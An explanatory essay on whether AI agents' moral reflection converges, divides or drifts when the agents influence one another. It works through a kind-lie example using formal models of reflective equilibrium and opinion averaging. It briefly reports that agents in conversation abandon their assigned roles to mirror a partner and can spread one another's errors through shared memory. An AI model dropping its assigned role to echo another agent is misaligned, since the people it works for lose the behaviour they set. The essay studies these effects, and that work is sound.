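# How Interaction Among AIs Changes Where Their Moral Reflection Ends Up

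## Moral reflection, alone and among others

Moral reflection is the revision of one's moral judgments and principles in light of reasons, cases and arguments. Philosophers have mostly described it as the work of a single thinker. AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, now answer moral questions too, often while interacting with other agents. They work in teams, read one another's notes, and post to each other on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent that encounters others' moral reflection may settle on a different view from the one it would have reached alone. Whether this happens and where it leads are questions for moral philosophy, the mathematics of how opinions spread and, mostly since 2025, experiments on language models.

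### Two agents and a kind lie

Suppose two agents, A and B, consider a case from *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), a study of moral reasoning across languages. Someone's close friend has spent months on a creative project and asks for an honest opinion. The person finds the work mediocre and unlikely to succeed, but calls it excellent and tells the friend to keep going. Was the lie permissible?

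The agents first answer separately. A says no, because the friend wanted the truth and will now spend more time on a project that will probably fail. B says yes, because the friend cares a lot about the work and honesty would hurt. B adds that nobody minds when a guest claims to love a present he dislikes. Then each agent reads the other's answer and answers again.

A had relied on the principle that false praise is wrong, but the guest's lie seems harmless to it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, list four ways of handling such a conflict. A can overrule its intuition and hold that the guest did wrong. It can set the case of the present aside and return to it after looking at other cases. It can change the principle, perhaps to "false praise is wrong when the listener will act on it". Or it can keep the principle but apply it less strictly,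 reasoning that a present is too different from a project that took months.

If A changes the principle so that it condemns the lie about the project and excuses the lie about the present, A's principle and its judgments about cases fit together. Philosophers call that state reflective equilibrium. The term comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who proposed the method for ethics in 1971. Carl Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a process in which the thinker adjusts principles and judgments to fit each other while taking in arguments and theories. The judgments are normally "considered" ones, made when the thinker is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The thinker may reject a principle because it conflicts with a firm judgment about a case, or give up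 a judgment because it conflicts with an attractive principle.

### Where reflection stops

An agent's endpoint is the moral view it reaches that further reflection no longer changes, if there is such a view. Calling this endpoint "reflective equilibrium" would be ambiguous, because writers use that term for two different things.

An agent is in temporary equilibrium when its principles and judgments agree for now. A is in that state after dealing with the case of the present, but B's next message might describe a nurse who tells a dying man that his estranged son is on the way, and A would have to start again. Final equilibrium is the only kind that gives an endpoint, and an agent reaches it only when no further case or argument would disturb its view.

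Baumgaertner and Lassiter define the difference precisely in their formal model. Their agents sort cases into accepted, rejected and not yet classified. Equilibrium requires that the agent's principle cover every accepted case and no rejected ones, and that no case remain unclassified. If the principle fits the accepted and rejected cases but some cases are still unclassified, they call the result a "pseudo" equilibrium. An agent that has not yet considered any cases is trivially in one. Real thinkers never run out of cases, so what they reach in practice looks much more like the pseudo kind.

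In Rawls's ideal, the thinker considers every principle that their judgments might plausibly fit, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments. Knight notes that Rawls doubted anyone could reach this ideal. Proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, which would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, nonetheless need something close to this final state. In *Dynamic ethics*, the philosopher Wibren van der Burg objects to the emphasis on a finished product because it treats reflection as only an instrument for finding permanent truths.

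Reflection may also have no single endpoint. Knight reports the objection that one person can reach different equilibria at different times, or can have several available at once because principles and judgments fit together in more than one way. Rawls accepted this, and also that the course of reflection may affect where it ends. If the order in which A considers cases helps determine its equilibrium, then B can change A's endpoint by choosing which case to bring up first.

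### The one-agent assumption

Much writing about moral reflection takes for granted that an agent's endpoint can be found without modeling how other agents change in response to it. This is the one-agent assumption. It is weaker than it may sound, since it does not require the agent to be a hermit. Put A's view of the kind lie on a scale from 0 (clearly wrong) to 100 (clearly fine), and write x(t) for that view at step t. Then

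x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t)),

where r(t) stands for the reasons, cases and opinions that A meets at step t, and f for A's way of reflecting on them. Other agents' opinions may well be among the things in r(t). A library full of their arguments poses no difficulty, because the books stay the same whatever A thinks. The difficulty starts when r(t) contains B's current view and B's current view depends on what A said earlier.

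A made-up rule shows how much A's endpoint can depend on whether B also changes its view. Suppose A starts at 20 and B at 80, and each moves a quarter of the way toward the view it has just read. If A keeps rereading B's first answer, A moves to 35, then to about 46, and eventually approaches 80. If B is also reading A, the two move to 35 and 65, then to 42.5 and 57.5, and converge on 50. Freezing B at its first answer would therefore put A's endpoint 30 points too high and show A firmly approving of a lie on which it is undecided.

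The assumption can hold even when the agents exchange such messages. Perhaps one argument settles the matter and A would have found it eventually, so nothing B sends changes where A ends up. A defender of the assumption therefore has to show either that there is no feedback between the agents or that the feedback doesn't change where they end up.

The philosophical tradition gives little guidance on which is true. Knight observes that the method, as Rawls first presented it and Norman Daniels developed it, is for one philosopher to work out her own views. Baumgaertner and Lassiter do consider a community, and they distinguish convergence within one person from convergence between people, but their agents reflect alone and compare results afterwards, which leaves the effects of interaction open. Van der Burg warns against "monological" models of reasoning, which contain only one voice.

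Some people who work on AI now reject the assumption that a group of agents can be understood by studying each agent alone. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) argues against it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team raises a related worry, that quirks which are harmless in a single agent might compound into results nobody wants. Neither point shows that where an AI's moral reflection ends up depends on its interaction with others.

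### How one AI can change another

AIs can influence each other most quickly through context, the text a language model reads while it produces an answer. When A reads B's reply, B's words enter A's context and affect what A writes next. A's parameters don't change, so a fresh copy of A would have no record of the exchange. This influence doesn't have to work through reasons. Agents in conversation sometimes abandon their assigned roles and mirror their partner, the failure that *Echoing* is named after.

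Stored memory can make one agent's influence on another outlast their conversation. By default, a language-model agent carries nothing over from one session to the next, so developers add memory modules, as *From Storage to Experience* (2026) explains. Agent A might save the line "B showed that kind lies are sometimes fine" and read it again a week later, when B is no longer there. Agents can also read each other's files. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the danger that other agents pick up one agent's error, write it down and base decisions on it. According to *Mind Viruses* (2026), files can keep an agent spreading an idea even after its context is wiped, though this doesn't mean the agent has deeply adopted the idea.

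An agent's memory can also change without other agents. Each time an agent condenses its notes, it loses some detail, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how repeated rewriting can turn a mild preference into a strong one. "Kind lies are sometimes fine" might become "kind lies are fine" without anyone arguing for the change.

Training one model on another's outputs changes the first model itself. Developers train models on text from the internet, and AIs write more and more of that text, so *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes a strong possibility that future models will learn from other models. If B's answers about kind lies are widespread online, A's successor may adopt them. This process takes months, while an exchange of messages takes seconds, but it affects every copy of the new model.

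### Convergence, division, polarization and drift

Some things that happen in a population can't happen with only two agents, so the next example has four. Their first answers are 20, 40, 60 and 80 on the same scale.

| Outcome | Views at the start | Views at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 44, 48, 52, 56 |
| Division | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 30, 30, 70, 70 |
| Polarization | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 10, 10, 90, 90 |
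| Drift | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 90, 90, 90, 90 |

Convergence means the agents' views come closer together over time. In the table, the gap between the lowest and highest shrinks from 60 points to 12. Agents can converge on a good view or a bad one.

Division means the agents settle into two or more lasting groups with different views. The lower pair averages 30 before and after, and the upper pair 70, so the agents within each pair have moved closer together while the gap between the pairs has stayed at 40. In polarization, the groups end up further apart than they began, and the gap grows to 80.

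Drift is harder to identify because its definition refers to causes. A population drifts when its views move in a direction that neither the agents' starting views nor new reasons account for. The starting range, from the lowest initial view to the highest, is 20 to 80, and averaging numbers within it cannot yield 90. The starting views therefore do not explain the result, but new reasons still might. If one agent had produced an excellent argument for kind lies, the same row of numbers would show learning instead of drift. The row also shows that drift and convergence can occur together.

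Small drifts are easy to miss if a researcher counts only the individuals that changed their minds. If each of the four agents moves up by 8 points, to 28, 48, 68 and 88, the average rises from 50 to 58. None of them has crossed the middle of the scale, so each would still give the same yes or no, and the researcher would report perfect stability. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) applies the term "value drift" to one simulated person at a time, comparing their position in the first two conversations with their position over the whole history. It examines the distribution of values across the population separately, and the two measurements can disagree.

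### Verdicts, values and reflection

A verdict is an answer about a case, such as "the lie was permissible". A value is something an agent gives weight to across many cases, such as honesty or a friend's feelings. Either can change without the other. If B points out that the friend has already decided to abandon the project next week, A may switch to "permissible" while caring about honesty as much as before, since the lie will no longer harm the friend. A may also come to give feelings more weight and still, on balance, judge the lie impermissible.

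Other cases help tell the two apart. The study that the friend's project comes from also includes a case in which a person hides a serious diagnosis from a partner who hopes to start a family. An agent that has come to rank comfort above candour should judge that person at least somewhat more leniently than before. If only its answer about the project has changed, there is little reason to think its values have changed.

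Reflection is a way of arriving at verdicts and values. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes three activities: producing moral judgments; moral reasoning, which includes deriving the principles one should follow; and moral reflection, which means critically examining one's own moral framework and revising it on finding an inconsistency. On Lu's account, a system that merely adjusts its outputs to rewards and penalties is not reflecting. Neither is an agent that copies its neighbor. An agent can also reflect at length without changing its verdicts or values.

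AI systems add a further complication because developers set rules for what their models may say. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models not to tell even white lies, and uses the disliked present as its example. But the rule governs Claude's own assertions, and Anthropic adds that it is not a principle about how Claude values honesty in general. Claude could follow it strictly and still judge that the guest did nothing wrong. In the October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) also forbids the assistant from telling white lies, and on moral questions it generally wants the assistant to give context without taking a stance. A model that declines to say whether the friend's lie was permissible may simply be following that instruction.

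Most experiments on groups of language models record only verdicts. A model that changes its answer from "no" to "yes" after discussion may have adopted a new value, applied an old value to a new fact, or simply imitated the others. One round of questions cannot show which of these happened, let alone whether the model's reflection has reached an endpoint.

### Four positions

Four views compete about what company does to moral reflection, and they give different forecasts for A and B.

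On one view, each agent can be analyzed alone, because where it ends up depends on its own way of reflecting and on the reasons there are to find. If so, A will end up wherever long solitary reflection would have taken it, and B can at most help it get there sooner.

Another holds that discussion brings agreement, because agents that keep taking one another's views into account come to hold more similar views. A and B should then agree on an answer somewhere between their original two, perhaps that a kind lie is permissible when little depends on it.

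A third view is that discussion leaves agents divided, because they listen mainly to those who already think much as they do or keep returning to their own commitments. A will still condemn the lie and B will still defend it, possibly with more conviction than before.

The remaining view is that discussion leads people to a position none of them held at the start, because the exchange itself pushes opinion in some direction. A and B might both conclude that the person had a duty to lie, although neither believed this at first or ever argued for it.

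## The view that each agent can be analyzed alone

The best argument for analyzing A alone begins with an ideal reasoner. Suppose A has already considered every argument about kind lies, including all those B could make, and has given each the weight it deserves. B can repeat an argument or put it more vividly, but that gives A no reason to change its view. For such a reasoner, other agents are one more source of input, like books or its own imagination.

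Actual agents haven't considered every argument, so a defender of this view has to add that A would eventually consider them all, and that it doesn't matter who supplies them or when. Some ways of reasoning do work like this. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. Say A puts the odds that the lie about the project was permissible at 1 to 4. If one argument triples the odds and another halves them, A ends at 3 to 8 regardless of which one B presents first.

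This reasoning is weaker if there is no end to the arguments A could hear. Suppose A starts at 50 on the 0 to 100 scale and each argument moves it by a fixed amount: up 10, down 5, up 3.3, down 2.5 and so on, with steps of 10 divided by each whole number in turn. If A hears them in that order, it approaches 56.9. If it hears two downward arguments after each upward one, it approaches 53.5, even though it still eventually hears every argument and each moves it by the same amount as before. Bernhard Riemann proved that a sum of this kind can be reordered to approach any number. Knowing that A will eventually hear every argument is therefore not enough to determine where it ends up.

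### Who relies on this picture

People who test the values of one model at a time rely on this view if they assume the results still hold when that model works among other models. Anthropic, for instance, gave four Claude models the full text of its constitution, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have, and asked each model 25 times whether it endorsed the text and what it would change. Claude Mythos Preview said yes in its opening sentence all 25 times. Claude Opus 4.6 also endorsed the text consistently, but only after working through tensions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it 12 times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so four times.

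It is hard to tell from these answers where a model's moral reflection would end up. Anthropic uses the constitution in training to shape Claude's behavior, so a yes may mainly show that the training worked. Sonnet's split suggests that one model, considering one text alone, doesn't always reach the same conclusion, though some of its other answers may have differed only in tone. Models may also influence one another slowly, because Anthropic lists several Claude models among the constitution's authors, and one model's opinion of the document could affect its successors' values.

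Coherent extrapolated volition does not make the one-agent assumption, though it can look as if it does. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want under better conditions. The essay's simplest example involves only one person, Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes and asks for the wrong box. If Fred knew where the diamond was, he would ask for the other box, so Yudkowsky counts that box as the one Fred wants in the relevant sense. Extrapolating further means asking what Fred would want if he also thought faster and were more the person he wished he were.

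The full definition also covers what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky explains that the AI should not extrapolate the person someone would become by making decisions "alone in a padded cell". One reason is realism, since people predictably interact. The other is that social influences help make people nicer, and an extrapolation without them would lose this effect. The AI could still ignore some influences, such as the pull of trashy television. He grants that social interaction is probably too complex to predict in practice, but thinks the same of a single person's volition.

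This definition lists growing up together separately from knowing more and thinking faster. The clause about growing up together would add nothing if knowing more and thinking faster made other people irrelevant. So the best-known proposal for extrapolating values does not treat people as ideal reasoners who have no need of each other, even though it lets the AI imagine them with far more knowledge than they have.

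### A formal model of solitary reflection

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) presents a model of a single agent's reflection that a computer can run. In the model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences, together with their negations and the logical relations between them. The agent's commitments are the sentences it accepts. It may have no view on some sentences, and its commitments may conflict in ways it hasn't noticed, but it never accepts both a sentence and its negation. The agent also has a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The theory's content is everything that follows from those principles.

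Three scores, each at most 1, measure how good a combination of theory and commitments is.

*Account* measures how well the theory fits the commitments. The agent goes through the sentences one by one, adding a penalty of 1 wherever the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, and 0.3 wherever the theory implies something the agent hasn't accepted. If the penalties add up to d and the list has n sentences, not counting negations, then account = 1 − (d/n)². Because of the square, the first small misfit lowers the score only slightly, and later ones lower it more.

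*Systematicity* is higher for theories that derive a lot from a few principles. With p principles and c sentences in the theory's content, systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)². A theory with a single principle always gets the maximum score of 1.

*Faithfulness* compares the agent's commitments with its initial ones. Each initial commitment that the agent drops or reverses carries a penalty of 1, and there is no penalty for adding new ones. The formula is the same as for *account*.

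The total is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1. The agent first picks the theory with the highest total given its current commitments, then picks the commitments with the highest total given that theory. It repeats the two steps until neither changes anything.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always stops. Every step that changes the agent's view raises the total, so the agent can never return to an earlier view. Because there are only finitely many combinations, the agent eventually runs out of improvements.

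### The kind lie, worked through

Take four sentences:

- P: The lie about the friend's project was wrong.
- G: The guest who claimed to love the present did nothing wrong.
- N: The nurse was wrong to tell the dying man that his son was on the way.
- R: Lying to spare someone's feelings is always wrong.

R implies P and N and contradicts G. Agent A starts out accepting P, G and N, and has no view on R. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) weights account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10. With those weights, the main options score as follows.

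| Step | Option | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a theory | R alone | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| | P, G and N as separate principles | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Revise commitments | Accept R, keep G | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |
| | Accept R, take no view on G | 0.994 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.991 |
| | Accept R, reject G | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

R alone fits A's judgments less well than the three separate principles do. It incurs a penalty of 1 for contradicting G and another 0.3 because A hasn't yet accepted R itself. But R is one principle instead of three, and its higher systematicity outweighs the worse fit. With R in place, A does best to give up G. After that, its theory and commitments match perfectly and nothing else changes, so A ends up condemning the guest it initially excused.

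Freivogel reports the corresponding result for a trolley problem with the same logical structure. An agent begins by thinking that a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. It ends up accepting the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone, and gives up the view that the bystander may divert the trolley.

Different weights can change A's conclusion even when the starting judgments and the logic stay the same. Suppose A cares much more about faithfulness and much less about systematicity, with weights of 0.46 on account, 0.10 on systematicity and 0.44 on faithfulness. Then the three separate principles beat R in the first step, by 0.972 to 0.951. A next rejects R because G rules it out, and its reflection ends there, with a total of 0.975 and the conclusion that the guest is innocent.

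Neither calculation includes B. If the sentences, their logical relations and the weights are all fixed, B cannot affect A's reflection. But Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method fixes the weights, whether they depend on the topic, or whether each agent may choose them. If B persuaded A that a good moral theory should be simpler, A could change its weights and end up condemning the guest without hearing any new argument about lying.

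Even with everything fixed, one agent can reach either of two endpoints. In another example from the same paper, an agent starts with five commitments. One principle implies three of them and contradicts a fourth, and a rival principle is its mirror image. The two principles can't both be true and nothing favors either, so a random choice in the first step determines which one the agent ends up with. A remark from B might settle that choice instead.

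The process can also stop too early, because each step improves only the theory or only the commitments. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting points, and it stopped at a combination with the highest possible total in 95% of cases. When they instead kept their four example cases and varied the weights at random, it did so in 88% of cases.

### How often solitary agents agree

Freivogel used the same model to test a common objection to reflective equilibrium, that people who use the method will not converge. The simulations covered 13,000 randomly generated topics of seven sentences each, with two random sets of starting commitments per topic, for 26,000 runs in all. The agents never interacted. Freivogel counted an endpoint only if no other combination of theory and commitments scored higher and the theory implied all of the agent's commitments and nothing else.

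About half the runs, 13,621, reached such an endpoint. Of these, 10,440 (77%) had just one. The rest had more than one, so the agent's starting point did not determine its conclusion. Both agents had exactly one endpoint on 2,444 topics, and they shared the same endpoint on 648 of those (27%).

The same pairs can also represent a single agent, with the two sets of starting commitments being A's before and after a conversation with B. In almost three cases out of four, the conversation would have changed A's endpoint. But two random starting points are usually far apart, and an ordinary conversation would presumably change A's commitments much less.

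Agreement looks higher on a looser measure, which counts two views as compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. By this measure, 7% of the paired starting points were compatible, against 31% of the paired endpoints. Of the pairs that started compatible, 83% stayed compatible, and 27% of the incompatible pairs became compatible. Part of this gain has little to do with agreement, because a starting point that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with everything, and reflection removes such contradictions. But average similarity also rose, from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical.

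Freivogel attributes the gain to systematicity, because few theories are both simple and rich in consequences. Further runs support this. The share of compatible pairs rose from 18% to 57% when systematicity had a weight of 0.55, but only from 13% to 23% when it had a weight of 0.10.

In a second set of simulations, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting points on each of 30 topics. On a typical topic, 870 of them led to an endpoint that met the strict standard, and there were only 22 different endpoints. Reflection therefore ruled out most combinations of views, but it ruled out no single view, because on all 30 topics every sentence was accepted at one endpoint and rejected at another.

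### One case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter got a more discouraging result with a different kind of agent. Their agents consider one case at a time rather than the whole topic at once. Each case is a string of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition, and when it conflicts with the principle, the agent has to use one of the four responses described earlier.

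When ten such agents reflected separately from different starting principles, they reached nearly ten different equilibria. There are 128 possible nontrivial equilibria, and ten agents choosing among them at random would reach 9.7 different ones on average, so reflection seems to have brought the agents hardly any closer together.

Starting with the same principle reduced divergence but did not prevent it. The more intuitions the agents had, the further they diverged, because every conflict between an intuition and a principle requires a choice. Two agents can both choose to change their principle as little as possible and still end up with different principles. If the central case is yes-yes-yes-no and an agent has to accommodate no-yes-yes-yes, it can change either the first feature or the last, and the two changes are equally small.

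Agents did well at reaching the same equilibrium only when they shared the starting principle, the habits for resolving conflicts, a ranking of which features matter most, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases. Even then, a little randomness in how they handled conflicts was enough to make them reach different equilibria, and they diverged more when the order differed. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried intuitions that followed a pattern, where an agent found a case intuitively acceptable only if it had a certain feature. This helped agents agree only when few cases came with intuitions.

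The order in which A considers cases matters because these agents never revise a verdict. Suppose A's principle is that false praise is wrong. A has no intuition about a man who compliments a colleague's dull speech, but it feels sure that the guest did nothing wrong. If A considers the man first, it applies its principle and condemns him. When it later changes the principle to excuse the guest, the new version must still count the man's compliment as wrong. If A considers the guest first, it may settle on "false praise is wrong when the listener will act on it", which permits the compliment. B could therefore steer A toward either result by choosing which case A considers first.

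### Why the two results differ

The agents in Freivogel's simulations can't be steered in this way. They have every sentence from the start and can take back any commitment, so their conclusions don't depend on the order of cases, and chance matters only when options tie. They also prefer simple theories, which reduces the number of conclusions they can reach. The agents in the other model don't have this preference and keep any principle that fits their verdicts so far.

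The locked verdicts were a deliberate simplification that helps ensure each agent reaches its own equilibrium. Baumgaertner and Lassiter see a trade-off, because rules that guarantee success for each agent can make it harder for agents to agree with each other.

The studies also differ in what they count as agreement. Freivogel counts views that fit together, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter's main results count only identical views, and among ten agents instead of two. Freivogel's pairs didn't do well at reaching identical views either. But the choice of measure can't explain the whole difference in results. When Baumgaertner and Lassiter looked for principles that were close but not identical, they found that the agents' principles mostly didn't overlap much, even when the agents started from the same principle and considered the cases in the same order.

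A language model in conversation is more like the second kind of agent. It receives cases one at a time, and its earlier answers stay in its context, where they may influence later ones. But it can reverse an earlier verdict, and it may well favor simple principles. Neither kind of agent resembles real AIs closely enough for us to tell how much the order of cases matters for them.

### Disagreement is not enough

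Philosophers worried about convergence long before anyone simulated it. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath grant for the sake of argument that one person who follows the method of reflective equilibrium will reach a single result. They deny that different people will reach the same one, because people begin with different judgments and the method may preserve the differences. They conclude that the method is too weak to justify moral beliefs, since a good method should bring rational people closer together over time if they follow it perfectly. They suggest that starting only from judgments one is justified in holding might help.

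The simulations support their main point about different starting points. They also suggest that the problem is more serious, since agents can reach different endpoints from the same starting point, and even a single agent sometimes has several possible endpoints.

If Kelly and McGrath are right, that counts against reflective equilibrium as a source of justification, but not against the assumption that each agent can be analyzed alone. Two agents can disagree forever even if each is perfectly predictable on its own. Each agent in these simulations reflected alone, so its endpoint never depended on another agent's responses. But the endpoint is easy to move, which does give reason to doubt the assumption. If A's conclusion depends on its weights, a coin toss or which case it considers first, B can change that conclusion in several ways without offering a better argument.

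### Whether a group's equilibrium means more

A single agent's equilibrium may also be a bad one. The LessWrong post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that moral reflection stops when a morality no longer favors changing itself, so the result is judged only by its own standards. Mistakes make this worse. Suppose an agent is trying to reconcile respect for human cultures with respect for individual freedom. If it drops either value at any point, its task becomes much easier and it may stop there, and the lost value is unlikely ever to come back.

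In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the discussion assumed a single AI. The reader noted that engineers run several copies of a process that might go wrong, and that someone with a new moral idea can try it out on other people. For the reader, an equilibrium is much more meaningful when a group reaches it, at least if the group's members differ. The reply was that groups can converge badly too. Human groups have obstacles to agreement that AI groups may lack, and unless we know what makes human discussion productive, we have no real reason to expect the same benefits from AIs. The reader then made the narrower proposal of keeping one extrapolated version of an AI as a reference for checking whether another has lost any values.

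Whether consulting a group of agents helps catch mistakes depends on how the agents influence each other. Suppose three agents each have a one in ten chance of dropping a value by mistake. If they reflect separately and their mistakes are independent, all three will drop it only once in a thousand times. If two of them follow whichever finishes first, all three will drop it one time in ten, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than one agent's opinion. Copies of the same model are likely to share mistakes even if they never talk. A reference copy is therefore most useful when it hasn't been listening to the others, and the case for consulting a group depends partly on its members having reflected alone.

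### Three conditions that would make the assumption safe

Add to the earlier formula for A's view, x(t), a term y(t) for what B says at step t, and let r(t) stand only for reasons and cases from elsewhere. The exchange then looks like this:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t), y(t))

y(t+1) = g(y(t), x(t))

The second line is the feedback that causes the difficulty. There are three ways out, and any one of them is enough.

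The first is that A ignores B. Then y(t) doesn't affect f, so we can delete it, along with the whole second line. An agent could ignore the others by never reading their messages, but it would miss their good arguments.

Even if A listens to B only a little, B can greatly change where A ends up after a long reflection. In the made-up rule from earlier, A and B start at 20 and 80 and meet at 50. If each moves only a hundredth of the way toward the other at each step, they take longer but still meet at 50, and freezing B at its first answer is as misleading as before. The effect of a small influence stays small in the long run only if something keeps pulling A back toward its own view.

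The second way out is for A to reach the same endpoint whatever order the arguments arrive in. B can then affect only how A gets there, and an analyst could replace the conversation with a list of the same arguments for A to read alone. This is the condition behind the ideal reasoner. A must also hear every relevant argument eventually, since B could otherwise change the endpoint by withholding one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents don't meet the condition on order. An agent that follows Bayes's rule does if the number of arguments is finite. Beisbart and colleagues' agents do too, ties aside, but only because all their sentences are there from the start.

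The third is that what B says doesn't depend on what A says. Then x(t) drops out of the second line, as it does when A reads an archive or follows a discussion without taking part. This may only need to be approximately true. If A moves a quarter of the way toward B at each step but B moves only a hundredth of the way toward A, they meet at 77.7, while holding B fixed gives 80. An agent that posts to thousands of others may affect them so little that its analyst can safely ignore the effect. But the analyst still has to know what the others will say, and they may be changing one another's minds.

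An agent can fail all three conditions and still end up where it would have alone, for instance if B's influence pushes it one way early on and back again later. Relying on this would require showing that the pushes cancel, which would be hard to do without modeling both agents.

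## The view that discussion brings agreement

The simplest model that includes both agents has each of them repeatedly average its own view with the other's. The American statistician Morris DeGroot set it out in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). Each agent gives every agent, itself included, an influence weight, which is the share of its next opinion that comes from that agent's present one. No weight is negative, each agent's weights add up to 1, and they stay the same from round to round. If wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives agent j, the rule for n agents is

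xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t).

The made-up rule from earlier, in which A and B each moved a quarter of the way toward the other, is one case of this. Suppose instead that A is much more stubborn than B. A gives its own view a weight of 0.9 and B's view 0.1, while B gives its own view 0.6 and A's view 0.4. On a scale from 0 (the kind lie was clearly wrong) to 1 (it was clearly fine), A starts at 0 and B at 1. After one round they are at 0.1 and 0.6, after two at 0.15 and 0.4, and they end up agreeing on 0.2.

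In each round, A moves a tenth of the gap between their opinions and B moves four tenths. Since B always moves four times as far as A, they meet a fifth of the way from A's first opinion to B's.

A's opinion counts four times as much as B's, whether or not A is right, because A is harder to persuade. If the lie was fine, B has given up a correct view for a mostly mistaken one. A's stubbornness might come from a good argument, or just as well from a line in its instructions.

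As with the earlier rule, freezing B at its first answer gives the wrong endpoint for A, here 1 instead of 0.2.

### When averaging guarantees agreement

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* that agents reach consensus if every agent influences every other, directly or through a chain of others, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own view.

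Without the first condition, two groups that ignore each other can each reach their own consensus. Without the second, A and B might each adopt the other's view completely and swap 0 and 1 forever.

The proof is easiest to see with two agents, A and B. Each takes at least 0.4 of its next view from A's current view and at least 0.1 from B's. Together these shares make up half of each agent's next view and are the same for both. The agents can therefore differ only in the other half, so the gap between them shrinks by at least half every round.

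In a larger group, two agents may have no source in common in a single round. But influence passes from agent to agent, so after enough rounds everyone's view includes some share, say 5%, of what one particular agent thought at the start of those rounds. The gap between the highest and lowest views therefore shrinks by at least 5% each time that many rounds pass, and it approaches zero.

The argument relies on constant weights. Suppose A and B first give each other a weight of a quarter, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and keep halving it. The weights never reach zero, but their views settle at about 0.36 and 0.64. Agents can also remain apart if they ignore anyone whose view is too far from their own.

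An agent's position in a network can also give it influence. The lecture slides *Is Rational Disagreement Possible?* (2014) cover the case where neighbors influence each other and each agent gives equal weight to itself and each of its neighbors. The weight of an agent's initial opinion in the consensus is then proportional to the number of agents it listens to, including itself. If one agent talks with four others who never talk to each other, its initial opinion counts two and a half times as much as any of theirs, even if all five are equally sensible.

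Averaging can still make a large group accurate. The slides summarize a result by the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson. If first opinions scatter randomly around the truth, their errors cancel out in a large enough group, provided that no small part of the group has too much influence. Copies of one language model share mistakes, so they fit the assumption of random scatter poorly.

### Whether the consensus is rational

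DeGroot's model shows that agents who keep averaging their opinions will agree, but it doesn't show that they should average them. The philosopher Lehrer and the mathematician Wagner argued that such a consensus is rational. Their 1981 book, *Rational Consensus in Science and Society*, applies the theory to ethics as well as to science and politics.

On their account, the weight A gives B expresses how reliable A thinks B is. Keith Lehrer had defended the procedure in a 1976 paper, which *Is Rational Disagreement Possible?* quotes at length. If A refuses to average, it in effect gives B a weight of 0. For Lehrer, that amounts to assuming that A couldn't be mistaken and B couldn't be right. Unless A is willing to assume this, it should move at least a little toward B's view. After one round they still disagree and A still thinks B somewhat reliable, so the same reasoning applies again. A has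 learned nothing new about B's reliability, so it should also keep the same weight. Lehrer concludes that the only alternative to consensus is dogmatism at some stage.

There is a better case for averaging once than for averaging repeatedly. A thinks B's opinion deserves a weight of 0.1, and after one round it has that weight in A's answer. By the end, B's first opinion has a weight of 0.2. B thought A's opinion deserved 0.4 but ends up giving it 0.8. Neither agent judged these final weights to be right. They arise because B's second answer already contains part of A's first, and A then averages it in as if it were new testimony. A could reasonably stop after one round without thinking itself infallible.

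Respect for B also doesn't determine which kind of average A should take. If two agents at 0.2 and 0.8 trust each other equally, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the geometric average (the square root of the product) is 0.4.

A further objection is that averaging leaves out the arguments. *Rational Consensual Procedure* defends the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational consensus comes from argument, against Lehrer and Wagner. If averaging replaces part of the discussion, it fails to use all the available information. If the discussion has already stopped, the agents could just as well treat the question as unresolved until they know more.

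Averaging is easier to defend when people want to agree. Friends choosing a restaurant may give weight to each other's wishes because they care about each other, and it makes sense for them to keep compromising until they settle on one. But the question for A is whether the lie was permissible, and a wish to agree with B has no bearing on the answer.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents follow Bayes's rule, have a common prior, and have common knowledge of their probabilities for some claim, those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if the agents have different evidence. A common prior means that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any evidence. Common knowledge means that each agent knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

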